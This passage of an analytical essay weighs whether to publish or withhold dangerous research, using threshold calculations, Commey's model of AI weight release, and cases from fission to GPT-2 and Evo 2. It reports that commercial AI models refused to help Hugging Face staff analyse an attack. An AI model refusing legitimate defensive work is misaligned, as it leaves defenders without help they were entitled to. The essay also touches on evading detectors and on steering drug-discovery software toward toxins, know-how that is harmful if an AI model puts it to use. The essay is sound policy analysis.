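| No rival | 50 | 2,000 | 2.5% |
| Rival in a year; benefit and harm the same every year | 5 | 200 | 2.5% |
| Rival in a year; most of the benefit comes this year, during an outbreak | 40 | 200 | 20% |
| Rival in a year; most of the harm comes this year, before a defence is ready | 5 | 1,600 | 0.31% |

A rival team therefore raises the threshold for withholding only if its publication would reproduce a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. In the last row, the rival makes the case for withholding much stronger, because a year's delay would prevent most of the harm and give up only a tenth of the benefit.

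The laboratory also has to be fairly sure that the rival exists. If there were only a 50% chance of a rival in the outbreak case, publishing now would save an average of 45 lives and H would average 1,100 deaths. The threshold would fall from 20% to 4.1%, because most of the expected harm comes from the possibility that nobody else publishes.

Commey cites July 2026 results from the UK's AI Security Institute in which the best models with downloadable weights performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months in tests from 2025. If that gap persists, a developer that withholds a model's weights may delay public access to similar cyber capabilities by only about half a year. But these figures measure the time between releases. An attacker may need longer to put a model to use, or may be able to steal one sooner.

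Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard the chance that another team will publish. Otherwise, if each of the ten teams expects the other nine to publish, each will estimate that its own paper adds almost no harm. All ten may then act on that prediction and make it true, publishing a result that none of them would have released alone.

But it would be odd to ignore a paper that is already at the printer's. A more workable rule is to take into account releases that the team can't influence, including discoveries by attackers, and to ignore releases by teams making the same decision for the same reasons. The team should try to contact those other teams before assuming they will publish, because they may be holding back too. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat kept quiet about signs that uranium could sustain a chain reaction, and Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that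 other physicists did the same.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Even if nobody else is about to publish, attackers or defenders might make the discovery themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe list other factors that determine which side gains more from publication. A paper helps attackers less if they don't read or understand research, or if they would need a lot of other knowledge and equipment to use it. Attackers may also gain from work meant for defence, for example by studying a published detector to learn how to avoid detection.

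Defenders gain little from a paper they can't use. If they can use it, the benefit depends on how many more people would start working on a defence, whether an effective one is possible, and how hard it would be to get it adopted. A defence that one company can install on its website is much easier to spread than one that millions of people must each adopt.

Security researchers have good reasons to publish software flaws, at least after giving the vendor time to respond. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install patches automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, which matters in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. The paper models a game between software vendors, their users and a hacker. In that model, disclosing flaws can be the best policy only when searching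 for unknown ones takes the hacker little effort. If the search takes a lot of effort, secrecy protects users better.

Other fields have less to gain from disclosure. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was for owners to stop using master keys, one building at a time. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build better shelters against a nuclear attack.

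Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI is often more like the master keys than the software. Many AI systems imitate people, so they exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals who faked a chief executive's voice, for example, exploited the habit of recognising people by voice. Nobody can patch that habit, and most people wouldn't want to give it up.

Detecting AI-generated material is only a partial defense. The team that built the fake-news generator Grover found that articles their detector missed were harder to detect from then on, unless the detector was trained on many new examples. A detector for cloned voices might have to monitor private telephone calls, and would sometimes flag real people. Defenders may also need the research less than attackers do, because they are often large technology companies with many AI researchers who could make the discovery themselves.

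Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, more often than publishing software flaws does. Their examples from 2020 are mostly about imitation, and the argument is weaker for AI systems that find software flaws, because defenders can patch the flaws as usual. They also recommend judging the whole line of research instead of a single paper. GPT-2's text was hard to steer towards a chosen message, which led some critics to think the model harmless, but researchers soon began to solve that problem in later models.

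### How long to keep quiet

If a defence is possible, a team can withhold the result until the defence is ready. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), Arora, Telang and Xu analyse this choice for software flaws. A disclosure policy gives the vendor a protected period to release a patch before the flaw becomes public. The length of that period also affects how quickly the vendor works and how good the patch is, so whoever sets the deadline has to consider how the vendor will respond.

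Suppose that publishing a flaw before the patch is ready would cause $100 million of damage, and publishing it afterwards would cause none. Each week the flaw stays unpublished, there is a 4% chance that attackers find it themselves and do $150 million of damage, $50 million more than if it were published, because nobody is watching for them. Waiting a week therefore adds $2 million of expected damage (4% of $50 million), but it also gives the vendor another week to finish the patch and avoid the $100 million loss. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of finishing the patch that week is above about 2%.

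The same comparison applies to a dangerous AI result, except that a software flaw usually has a vendor who can fix it, while there may be nobody whose job is to defend against a new AI capability. If no one is working on a defence, delaying publication only gives attackers more time to make the same discovery unnoticed. A research team that delays publication should tell people who could build a defence and agree on a publication date with them.

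### Who finds a substitute first

Commey's model of AI releases, described in the second section, combines several of these considerations. He calls it *asymmetric proliferation* when attackers find substitutes for a restricted model faster than defenders do.

His formulas estimate the share due to publication. Let λ be the rate at which a group finds substitutes and ρ the discount rate, which sets how much less later benefits and harms count. If the model stays restricted, the group still gets a fraction λ / (λ + ρ) of the discounted use it would have had with immediate release. Release adds the remaining ρ / (λ + ρ).

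With Commey's baseline numbers, release accounts for 27% of sophisticated attackers' use of the capability and 33% of defenders' use. Suppose the threshold would be 2.5% if nobody could find a substitute, and that sophisticated attackers cause all the harm and defenders get all the benefit. Multiplying the harm by 27% and the benefit by 33% raises the threshold only to about 3.1%. If all the harm came from petty criminals instead, who have almost no substitutes, the threshold would fall to about 0.8%. The kind of attacker matters much more here than the difference in speed between sophisticated attackers and defenders.

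A model's usefulness to each side can also matter more than how quickly each side finds a substitute. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find a substitute in six months on average and defenders in two years, but the model is five times as useful to attackers. After one year, release has still added slightly more to the attackers' expected capability than to the defenders'. In another example, the model is equally useful to both sides, but attackers take much longer to find a substitute, and release adds about 3.7 times as much to the attackers' expected capability as to the defenders'.

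#### When release becomes better than control

In a simplified version of the model, Commey derives how fast attackers must find substitutes before releasing the weights is better than controlling access. Imagine first that attackers could never find a substitute, so that release would do some net damage compared with control. Let θ be that damage divided by the harm that sophisticated attackers would do if they had the model from the start. Release is better when attackers find substitutes at a rate above

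ρθ / (1 − θ)

With his discount rate of 0.35 a year, a θ of 0.6 means release is better if attackers would find a substitute within about 1.9 years on average. A θ of 0.9 shortens that to about four months.

Sometimes there is no switching point. If θ is 1 or more, which can happen when petty criminals would do a great deal of damage with the model, control is better no matter how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes. If release would do no net damage even when those attackers could never find a substitute, release is always at least as good as control.

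#### Whether defenders can use a head start

Selected defenders who get the model before the public gain from it only if they protect themselves in time, as the second section explained. If μ is the rate at which they deploy their protection, λ the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ the length of the head start in years, Commey's formula for the chance that they succeed is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

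A long head start can be almost worthless when defenders are slow and attackers are fast. If defenders need two years on average, attackers need three months, and the head start lasts one year, it works only about 11% of the time. Extending it indefinitely would hardly help, because its chance of working cannot exceed one in nine. Defenders would have to work faster, so Commey recommends tying early access to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems.

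Restrictions can also hinder defenders in ways that the length of a delay doesn't measure. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models refused because the material looked like an attack. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, a model they could run on their own computers. Commey notes that the incident doesn't show how often such refusals happen, or that releasing more models would have prevented the break-in.

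#### How much weight the results can bear

With his baseline inputs, Commey's full comparison favours a defender-first release, with public release after about 1.7 years. Immediate release of the weights with safeguards ranks a close second, followed by controlled access and then release with minimal restrictions. He chose the inputs to illustrate how the model works and didn't estimate them from data. He also warns against treating the 1.7 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year limit he imposed.

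He then tried 2,048 combinations of inputs. Release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first release in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't probabilities. Controlled access was best in only 7.7% of cases when he narrowed the ranges, but in 32.3% when he widened them, almost as often as release with safeguards. Controlled access was also best far more often when there was more petty misuse, in 38.2% of cases in the highest quarter of the range for such misuse compared with 2.5% in the lowest.

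Better data could narrow these ranges. Nobody has yet measured how long sophisticated attackers take to find an adequate substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, or how much harm would come from people who could cause it only with a public release. The model also needs an estimate of how much harm a catastrophe would do as an input, which a laboratory applying it to a tool that could help start an epidemic would have to make itself.

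## Publication decisions in nuclear physics and virology

Scientists who have faced these decisions rarely wrote down a probability or a threshold. But their letters, telegrams, committee votes and recollections show roughly how likely and how severe they thought the danger was, and what they expected to lose by not publishing.

### Fission: the first attempt at secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis, began worrying about nuclear weapons in 1933. He realised that if an atom struck by one neutron released two, the process could repeat and grow into a chain reaction of enormous power. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and proposed in 1935 that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in a few friendly countries. Leading British physicists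 found scientific secrecy alien and thought his chain reaction would not work, which was true of the versions he then had in mind.

In January 1939 Szilard, by then in America, learned that German chemists had split the uranium atom. If the split also released neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to urge his colleague Enrico Fermi to keep quiet about this possibility. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that he and Rabi went to ask Fermi why, and Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a "remote possibility". Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent isn't remote if it means we may die, and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him a ten percent chance of dying of pneumonia.

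Rabi's view was that whether a probability is small enough to ignore depends on what you could lose, which also follows from the break-even formula. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi, this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, but to Szilard it meant assuming it would happen and taking precautions.

Fermi's ten percent was the chance of a chain reaction, which was only one step towards a bomb. Physicists in early 1939 imagined a bomb as tons of natural uranium, and they were right to doubt that anyone would build one soon. But their reasons for doubt didn't apply to the two routes that later worked. Nobody had yet seriously considered separating out the rare form of uranium used in the Hiroshima bomb, and nobody had discovered plutonium, which was used in the Nagasaki bomb.

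On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the strongest French group, to say that physicists in New York might propose secrecy and would cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission but didn't mention secrecy, so the French had good reason to expect him to publish. No cable came, and in March the French group reported that fission releases neutrons.

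The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and had already sent their papers to a journal. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to hold them back. Fermi disliked the idea, but agreed to follow the majority and asked the journal to wait. On 31 March Szilard's group cabled Paris with a detailed plan. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them until it was clearly safe. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

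This plan combined delay with managed access. It kept much of the benefit of publishing, since the leading groups would still learn from one another and authors would still get credit. Prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised support. Niels Bohr, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the time, doubted that a bomb was feasible or that important results could stay secret, but agreed to cooperate.

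Joliot refused. According to Weart, he believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he and his colleagues thought that nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop it. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. Even if everyone did, they expected copies of the papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union, where scientists surely already understood the importance of chain reactions.

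The French also believed that the secret was out. They first replied that the proposal was very reasonable but too late, because the American press had reported the Washington group's work in February. That work concerned a different and harmless effect. Szilard cabled to explain this, but the French still decided to publish.

George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, then concluded that secrecy was hopeless and let his own group's papers appear. Szilard later said that Pegram, too, had relied on a mistake. Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois knew about the Columbia results and took this as evidence that they had spread. But Szilard himself had told the physicist, on condition that he keep them secret. Both groups therefore overestimated how much of the harm would happen even if they didn't publish.

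On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Weart credits it with prompting scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, to approach their governments, which then began research programmes.

It is hard to say how much time the French paper saved anyone. Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that a chain reaction was easy to think of once physicists knew about fission. Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer thought of it independently within about a week. Measuring the neutrons was much harder, and Weart knows of only two groups that were doing so at the time. Without the paper, the idea would still have spread, but German officials might have waited longer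 for convincing evidence.

### The embargo of 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. The US government had set up a committee on uranium but left secrecy to the physicists, so Szilard kept persuading them one at a time to withhold their work. In February 1940 he sent a journal his own paper on how to build a reactor and asked the editor not to print it. He also used the paper to press the government, warning it through Albert Einstein that he would publish unless it acted.

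In the spring, Fermi measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, which determined whether carbon could be used in a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard suggested withholding the result, but this time Pegram sided with Szilard. Soon afterwards, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element. Turner hadn't realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb, and he agreed to withhold the paper.

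Persuasion failed when Szilard didn't know about a paper in advance. In June two physicists at Berkeley, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, published the first step of the process that Turner had predicted, because they hadn't seen its connection to fission. A rule that relies on authors to report dangerous work fails when they don't know the work is dangerous.

Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already begun writing to journal editors to propose a more systematic scheme, in which they would send papers on fission to a committee he chaired under the National Academy of Sciences. The committee would clear harmless papers for publication and circulate sensitive ones among a limited number of researchers. It would eventually publish the sensitive papers too, with their original dates and a tribute to the authors' public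 spirit. Within weeks the scheme covered all American fission research, although the government took no part in it.

The physicists' beliefs about severity had changed since 1939. As the German army overran France, Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such scheme six months earlier. The scheme was also easier to join. It came from a respected institution instead of a few refugees, it didn't depend on foreign laboratories, and nearly every important American physics paper passed through one journal. Szilard had suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications before they had established their reputations.

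Soviet physicists noticed that prominent American scientists had stopped appearing in the journals and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb, a drawback of secrecy that its supporters may not have foreseen.

#### Did the secrecy matter?

Weart suggests that withholding Fermi's carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists measured the same quantity in January 1941, got a figure more than twice Fermi's, and abandoned carbon for heavy water, which they never had enough of. If Fermi had published, they might have looked for their mistake.

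Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this. They re-examined the wartime reports and found that German graphite really was unsuitable because it contained too much boron. A German physicist detected the boron within months. The army still gave up on graphite in February 1942 because it thought making a purer kind was practically impossible, and Germany was severely short of the coke it would have needed. The Americans succeeded largely because they found an exceptionally pure coke in Pennsylvania. Park and colleagues also think Fermi obtained his figure through experimental errors, and when Manhattan Project scientists repeated the measurement in 1942, the result was about 60% higher.

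If they are right, publication would have given German physicists a better number but not the material to use it. Katja Grace reached a similar conclusion about Szilard's whole campaign in a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which presents her findings without separately vetting them, secrecy probably slowed the German project in expectation but may have made little difference, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

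That doesn't make the embargo a mistake. In 1940 the American physicists could not have known how impure German graphite was. They were weighing delayed publication and credit against an unknown chance of helping Hitler get an atomic bomb.

### The H5N1 bird flu papers

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, told a conference in Malta that his team had made the H5N1 bird flu virus contagious among laboratory mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion with a different kind of experiment. The US government had funded the work.

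H5N1 seldom infects people and doesn't spread reliably between them, but it often kills those it does infect. Lewis and colleagues cite 454 deaths among 860 laboratory-confirmed cases since 2003, or about 53%. The true rate is probably lower, since doctors are more likely to test people who are seriously ill. But even a tenth of 53% would be catastrophic in a virus that spread as easily as ordinary flu. The 1918 flu killed at least 50 million people with a fatality rate of only about 2.5%.

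The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed both papers before publication. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members gave no probability of misuse. They argued mainly from how severe the consequences could be, and concluded that the potential harm of full publication exceeded the benefits.

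In March 2012 the board considered revised manuscripts and changed its mind. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The majority said the revised papers wouldn't immediately enable anyone to endanger public health. They also said knowing which mutations to look for could improve bird flu surveillance, and that international work against flu depends on sharing information freely. Fouchier had clarified that the animals that caught his virus through the air hadn't died, which made it look less dangerous than early reports had suggested.

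The options had also changed. In December the board had expected the government to find a way to give the missing details to flu researchers and health officials who needed them. By March officials still had no workable system, partly because of export and freedom of information laws, so the remaining choice was to publish the papers in full or withhold the details from almost everyone.

Losing that middle option could have changed votes even if nobody's view of the danger had changed. In the vaccine example, managed access is best at a hazard probability of 1.5%, but full publication is best if managed access is unavailable. A board member who judged the flu papers the same way would have voted for restriction in December and for publication in March.

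Some of the six dissenters remained unconvinced. One of them, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that the meeting had been organised in a way that favoured publication. The Dutch government tried to control the release of Fouchier's paper through its export rules, but eventually gave him a licence. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June 2012.

Lewis and colleagues think the arguments over publication remain largely unresolved. Opponents said the genetic sequences would make it much easier for someone to create a dangerous flu strain. Supporters replied that all the mutations already existed in natural strains, though not all in the same one, so the virus might be evolving in that direction by itself. If so, the papers were more valuable as a warning. But they could still have added significantly to the danger, because an attacker who couldn't have worked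 out the right combination might have been able to copy it.

The board also reviewed the papers too late to contain their most general finding. By the time it gave its advice, Fouchier had announced at a conference that the virus could become contagious, and journalists had reported it. Lewis and colleagues warn that such public arguments add to the hazard, and they recommend looking for hazards before the work begins. Flu researchers paused experiments of this kind in early 2012, and after the pause officials began vetting some proposals before funding them.

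### Botulinum "type H"

In the 2013 botulinum case from the first section, the researchers believed they had found an eighth type of toxin and asked to keep its genetic sequence out of public databases. The journal agreed because there was not yet an antitoxin.

The lack of a known treatment was a good reason to withhold the sequence, because it made clear what would change the decision. A working treatment would greatly reduce the severity of an attack and leave only a weak case for secrecy. The sequence became public once other laboratories had shown that an existing antitoxin worked.

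The danger was a false alarm, and withholding the sequence had done little harm. The researchers could still publish it, and there had been no outbreak whose treatment depended on it. If they had published immediately and been right about the antitoxins, nobody could have withdrawn the information. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues recommend taking this asymmetry into account in decisions under deep uncertainty.

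Lewis and colleagues are more critical, because secrecy also made it harder for other groups to work on a treatment or check the risk. They quote a commentary that calls it unethical to delay competitors for personal, professional or commercial reasons. If the toxin had been as dangerous as its discoverers believed, a delay in finding a treatment could have led to deaths.

Both views are compatible with keeping the sequence out of public databases. Other laboratories exposed the error once they had access, which they could have been given from the start without a public release. The discoverers could have sent samples to two or three independent laboratories before announcing that no treatment worked. That might have prevented the false alarm, with no more risk of misuse than the eventual sharing involved.

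### Horsepox

In 2016 a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox isn't known to cause serious illness in people, and it may no longer exist in nature. But it is related to smallpox, which killed about 30% of the people it infected until vaccination eradicated it. The only known stocks of smallpox are in two secure laboratories, in the United States and Russia. Critics worried that if a small university team could make horsepox, somebody else could make smallpox.

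*Science* and *Nature Communications* rejected the paper. An editor at *Science* reportedly told the team that it contained too little new biology to justify the work of a dual-use review, so the rejections don't show that the editors thought it too dangerous to print. A third journal, *PLOS ONE*, sent the paper to a committee on dual-use research, which decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018. As in the unilateralist's curse, one journal's acceptance was enough to make the work public despite the other two journals' rejections.

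The team gave two main reasons for the work. Horsepox might provide a safer vaccine against smallpox, and a company that employed a member of the team hoped to develop such a vaccine. Evans also said that scientists had already made other viruses from scratch, so governments needed to accept that smallpox could be made too and prepare for it.

Critics such as the biosecurity specialists Gregory Koblentz and Tom Inglesby thought the benefit was small. Governments already had large stocks of smallpox vaccine, including a newer one with fewer side effects, and there was little demand for another. US regulators approved the newer vaccine in 2019, while the horsepox vaccine was still in development. The critics also thought the added harm was substantial, because the paper showed that a small team with a modest budget could do the work and described methods that might work for smallpox.

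Evans's argument about preparedness is hard to reconcile with the claim that publication was harmless. Governments learned little from the demonstration if everyone already knew that such a virus could be made, and if governments needed a demonstration to believe it, some potential attackers may have needed one too. The argument works only if governments learned more from the demonstration than attackers did, or could do more with what they learned.

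The same disagreement arose over the 2001 mousepox experiment. Lewis and colleagues report that the Australian government favoured publication partly because another laboratory might otherwise create a more dangerous virus by accident. Some experts later credited the paper with showing that vaccines alone weren't enough and prompting work on drugs against smallpox. Others thought information about how to modify such a virus could only do harm. Another group of Australian researchers argued that the experiment should never have gone ahead because its result was predictable.

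Evans described the work to a World Health Organization committee in 2016, and the press reported it in July 2017, both before *PLOS ONE* made its decision. The journal could still withhold the method, but people already knew that the work had been done. That reduced both the harm and the benefit of publishing the paper, since governments had already received the warning.

### How far these cases can guide other decisions

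The people in these cases should be judged by whether their estimates fitted the evidence they had and whether they acted sensibly on those estimates, because a reasonable decision can still turn out badly. A chain reaction proved possible, but Fermi's ten percent wasn't necessarily a poor estimate. Similarly, the botulinum researchers weren't wrong to be cautious just because an antitoxin worked.

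The record also contains too few cases to show that publication is safe. The mousepox, H5N1 and horsepox results were all published in full, and there is no public evidence that anyone has used them in an attack. But if each had carried a 20% chance of leading to an attack by now, the chance of no attack would still have been 51%. Even a 1% chance per publication would be far too high for the worst harms, and ruling it out at the usual 5% significance level would require about 300 such publications without an attack.

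The best-known cases aren't typical, because results become famous when scientists argue about them in public, and nobody argues about a dangerous project that a researcher quietly abandoned. According to Lewis and colleagues, stories circulated after the mousepox paper of researchers who had destroyed their virus stocks when they got a surprising and potentially hazardous result. If these stories are true, the historical record leaves out many of the most cautious decisions, and nobody can say whether those decisions prevented a disaster or wasted a useful discovery.

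No one can rerun history with the opposite publication decision. The atomic bomb comes closest to a test because all five major powers in World War II tried to build one. Ord describes this as something of a natural experiment, but warns that other technologies may develop quite differently, especially without a world war.

His account does offer some evidence about how quickly others make the same discovery. Three physicists thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. But physicists had been splitting uranium for four years before anyone understood what they were doing, and the American bomb programme overlooked an essential idea for two years until British scientists pointed it out. A team that publishes because it expects someone else to find the same result soon may therefore be right, but it may also be wrong by years.

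## AI models and tools that were held back or released in part

The journals that handled the bird flu papers could have printed the conclusions without the methods. Removing the dangerous part of an AI model is much harder, because the same ability often serves both honest and dishonest users. For example, a model that can write convincing news reports can also fabricate them. When developers can't remove the hazard, they have to decide who can use the model.

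### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. GPT-2 had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a given opening for several coherent paragraphs, but even on familiar subjects it produced a reasonable sample only about half the time. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, and withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights.

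The worst outcome was far less severe than a pandemic. Some misuse was quite likely, but propagandists could already hire writers, so the added harm depended on how much cheaper or better the model would make their work. OpenAI didn't claim to know how large that harm would be. It called its decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped that fewer would do so at first and that the delay would leave time for discussion.

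#### What OpenAI looked for between stages

OpenAI released four versions over nine months. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger ones.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters (number of weights) | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
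| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The last step added only 0.19 points, and OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the full model. Comparing each version with what is already public is a sensible way to estimate added harm. But a developer that looks only at the latest step could release a dangerous model through a series of small increases, so it should also compare the final version with the first.

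OpenAI also looked for misuse of GPT-2. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, divided possible attackers into people with few skills, competent programmers, and well-resourced groups such as states. They monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation and found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, which had declined by mid-May, but no actual misuse. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted their interest. If so, OpenAI's warning created a small attention hazard.

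This was reasonable evidence about spammers and amateurs, but weak evidence about states, which don't plan their operations on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Their partners at the Middlebury Institute, which studies terrorism, also showed that misuse was possible by training versions of the model on extremist writing and generating propaganda for four ideologies.

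Detection offered only limited protection. OpenAI's best detector identified text from the full model about 95% of the time, but OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. If 10,000 of a million posts were machine-written, a detector that classified 95% of each kind correctly would flag 9,500 of them, along with 49,500 posts written by people. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag 990.

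Grover's developers had argued that researchers need fake-news generators like theirs to build good detectors, which would be a reason to release them. OpenAI's results partly contradicted this, because its best detector was built on a model that doesn't generate text and was trained on samples of GPT-2's output. OpenAI had published samples from all four versions of GPT-2 in May, six months before it released the full model, so outside researchers could work on detection without the generator.

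#### The charges of publicity-seeking and futility

Many AI researchers criticised OpenAI's decision. Anima Anandkumar accused the company of using the danger as clickbait. Lipton (2019), in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, thought OpenAI might be sincerely worried but had a history of using publicity to promote immature work. He also saw no point in withholding a model so close to other researchers' work, and expected similar work from any of dozens of laboratories within a month or two.

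Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied to Anandkumar that the company was worried about impersonation and fake news. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo, which The Next Web described as ordinary. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. OpenAI's motives are hard to establish, and they don't determine whether the model was dangerous. But the publicity attracted the people whom OpenAI then had to monitor.

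Lipton was right that others could reproduce the model, though a public copy took longer than a month or two. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, but none had released a full-sized version. Later that month, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University released one. In *OpenGPT-2*, they said they wanted to let others build on the model, which OpenAI's decision had prevented. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also trained a copy and intended to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In *Addendum*, he said his copy was weaker than the original but might still have some effect. As in the unilateralist's curse, one team's decision to publish was enough to make the model public, even though Leahy had held back his copy.

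OpenAI had tried to coordinate with these groups and found it difficult. Solaiman and colleagues report that they were largely unable to find out how far other replication efforts had got, and that before the announcement they hadn't known whether anyone else would soon publish a similar system. A team's estimate of what others will do may therefore be little better than a guess. It took much longer, more than two years, for anyone to openly publish a model comparable to GPT-3, the next in the series.

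Other developers had released larger language models by November 2019, but OpenAI still released the full GPT-2 to complete its test of staged release. It reported no strong evidence of misuse. Willison (2024) noted that anyone could by then train a model of the same class for about $20. He was commenting on Clark's essay about the GPT-2 decision, which compared forecasting AI risks to trading, where someone can correctly predict what will happen but get the timing wrong.

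The delay probably prevented little harm, but it also held back few benefits, since the smaller versions already supported writing aids and other useful tools. Its main benefit was practice in restricting release. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that procedures for doing this are more worth developing early if much more dangerous systems are coming soon than if they are far off. But a false alarm may also lead people to take the next warning less seriously.

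### The drug-discovery generator

In 2021 a Swiss government laboratory that studies chemical and biological threats invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to discuss how people might misuse AI for drug discovery. The company's software proposed new molecules and predicted their effects. To prepare for the talk, its researchers steered the software towards toxic molecules, which they normally had it avoid. Within six hours it had proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons.

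Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins described the exercise in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). They reported in general terms what they had done and how quickly it had worked, but withheld the molecules, which they had designed but not synthesized. They admitted that in years of designing drugs they had hardly thought about misuse, and they wanted to warn others in the field.

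A chemical weapon can kill many people, but it doesn't spread from person to person as a virus does, so the worst outcome is much smaller than a pandemic. Making a weapon also takes much more than predicting that a molecule is toxic. The Aum Shinrikyo cult had trained chemists and plenty of money, yet its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed just over a dozen people. An obvious criticism of the study is that it made untested predictions sound like usable weapons. The researchers could reply that they claimed only to show how easily someone could misuse such software, and that some of the predictions matched weapons known to work.

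In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, Hagendorff (2019) grades the availability of research from a mere idea, through papers, data, trained models and code, to a ready-made product, and warns that even an idea can be an "idea hazard". In this case the idea was the article's main message, so withholding the molecules did nothing to contain it.

The harm the article added depends on how many people lacked only the idea. Anyone able to build such software could probably have worked out that a program for avoiding poisons might also find them. Someone without that expertise would still have had to make and deliver a weapon, and chemists who could do so already knew of many poisons. Probably few dangerous people learned anything they needed from the article, but it may have made the idea more tempting, because a demonstration with striking numbers attracts more attention than a general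 remark.

The researchers' surprise at their own result complicates this argument. As with the horsepox paper, a warning that specialists needed may also have been news to some potential attackers. The case for publishing is stronger here because the developers who needed the warning worked at many companies and universities, so a private briefing would have missed most of them. These developers could also act on the warning by restricting access to their software. The team could perhaps have left out the numbers, but a vaguer warning would have been easier to ignore.

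There is no public evidence that anyone has used the article to make a weapon. This is only partly reassuring, because an unsuccessful attempt might never become public.

### Evo 2

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous things by leaving some data out of its training. Evo 2 learns from DNA much as a language model learns from text, and it can predict the effects of mutations and propose new sequences. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released it with several partners in February 2025. They published the weights, the code and the training data, but they had left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes out of that data to avoid helping anyone design a dangerous virus. Eukaryotes include people, other animals and plants. The worst outcome was a pandemic, so even a small probability of harm could have justified the precaution.

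The exclusion worked as intended on the released model. Its developers reported that it performed poorly on the excluded viruses and that its predictions about mutations in proteins from human viruses were close to chance. This also made it nearly useless for tracking dangerous variants or designing vaccines and antiviral drugs. It could still help to judge whether a mutation in a human gene causes disease. It had also learned from bacteria-infecting viruses, which doctors may be able to use against resistant infections.

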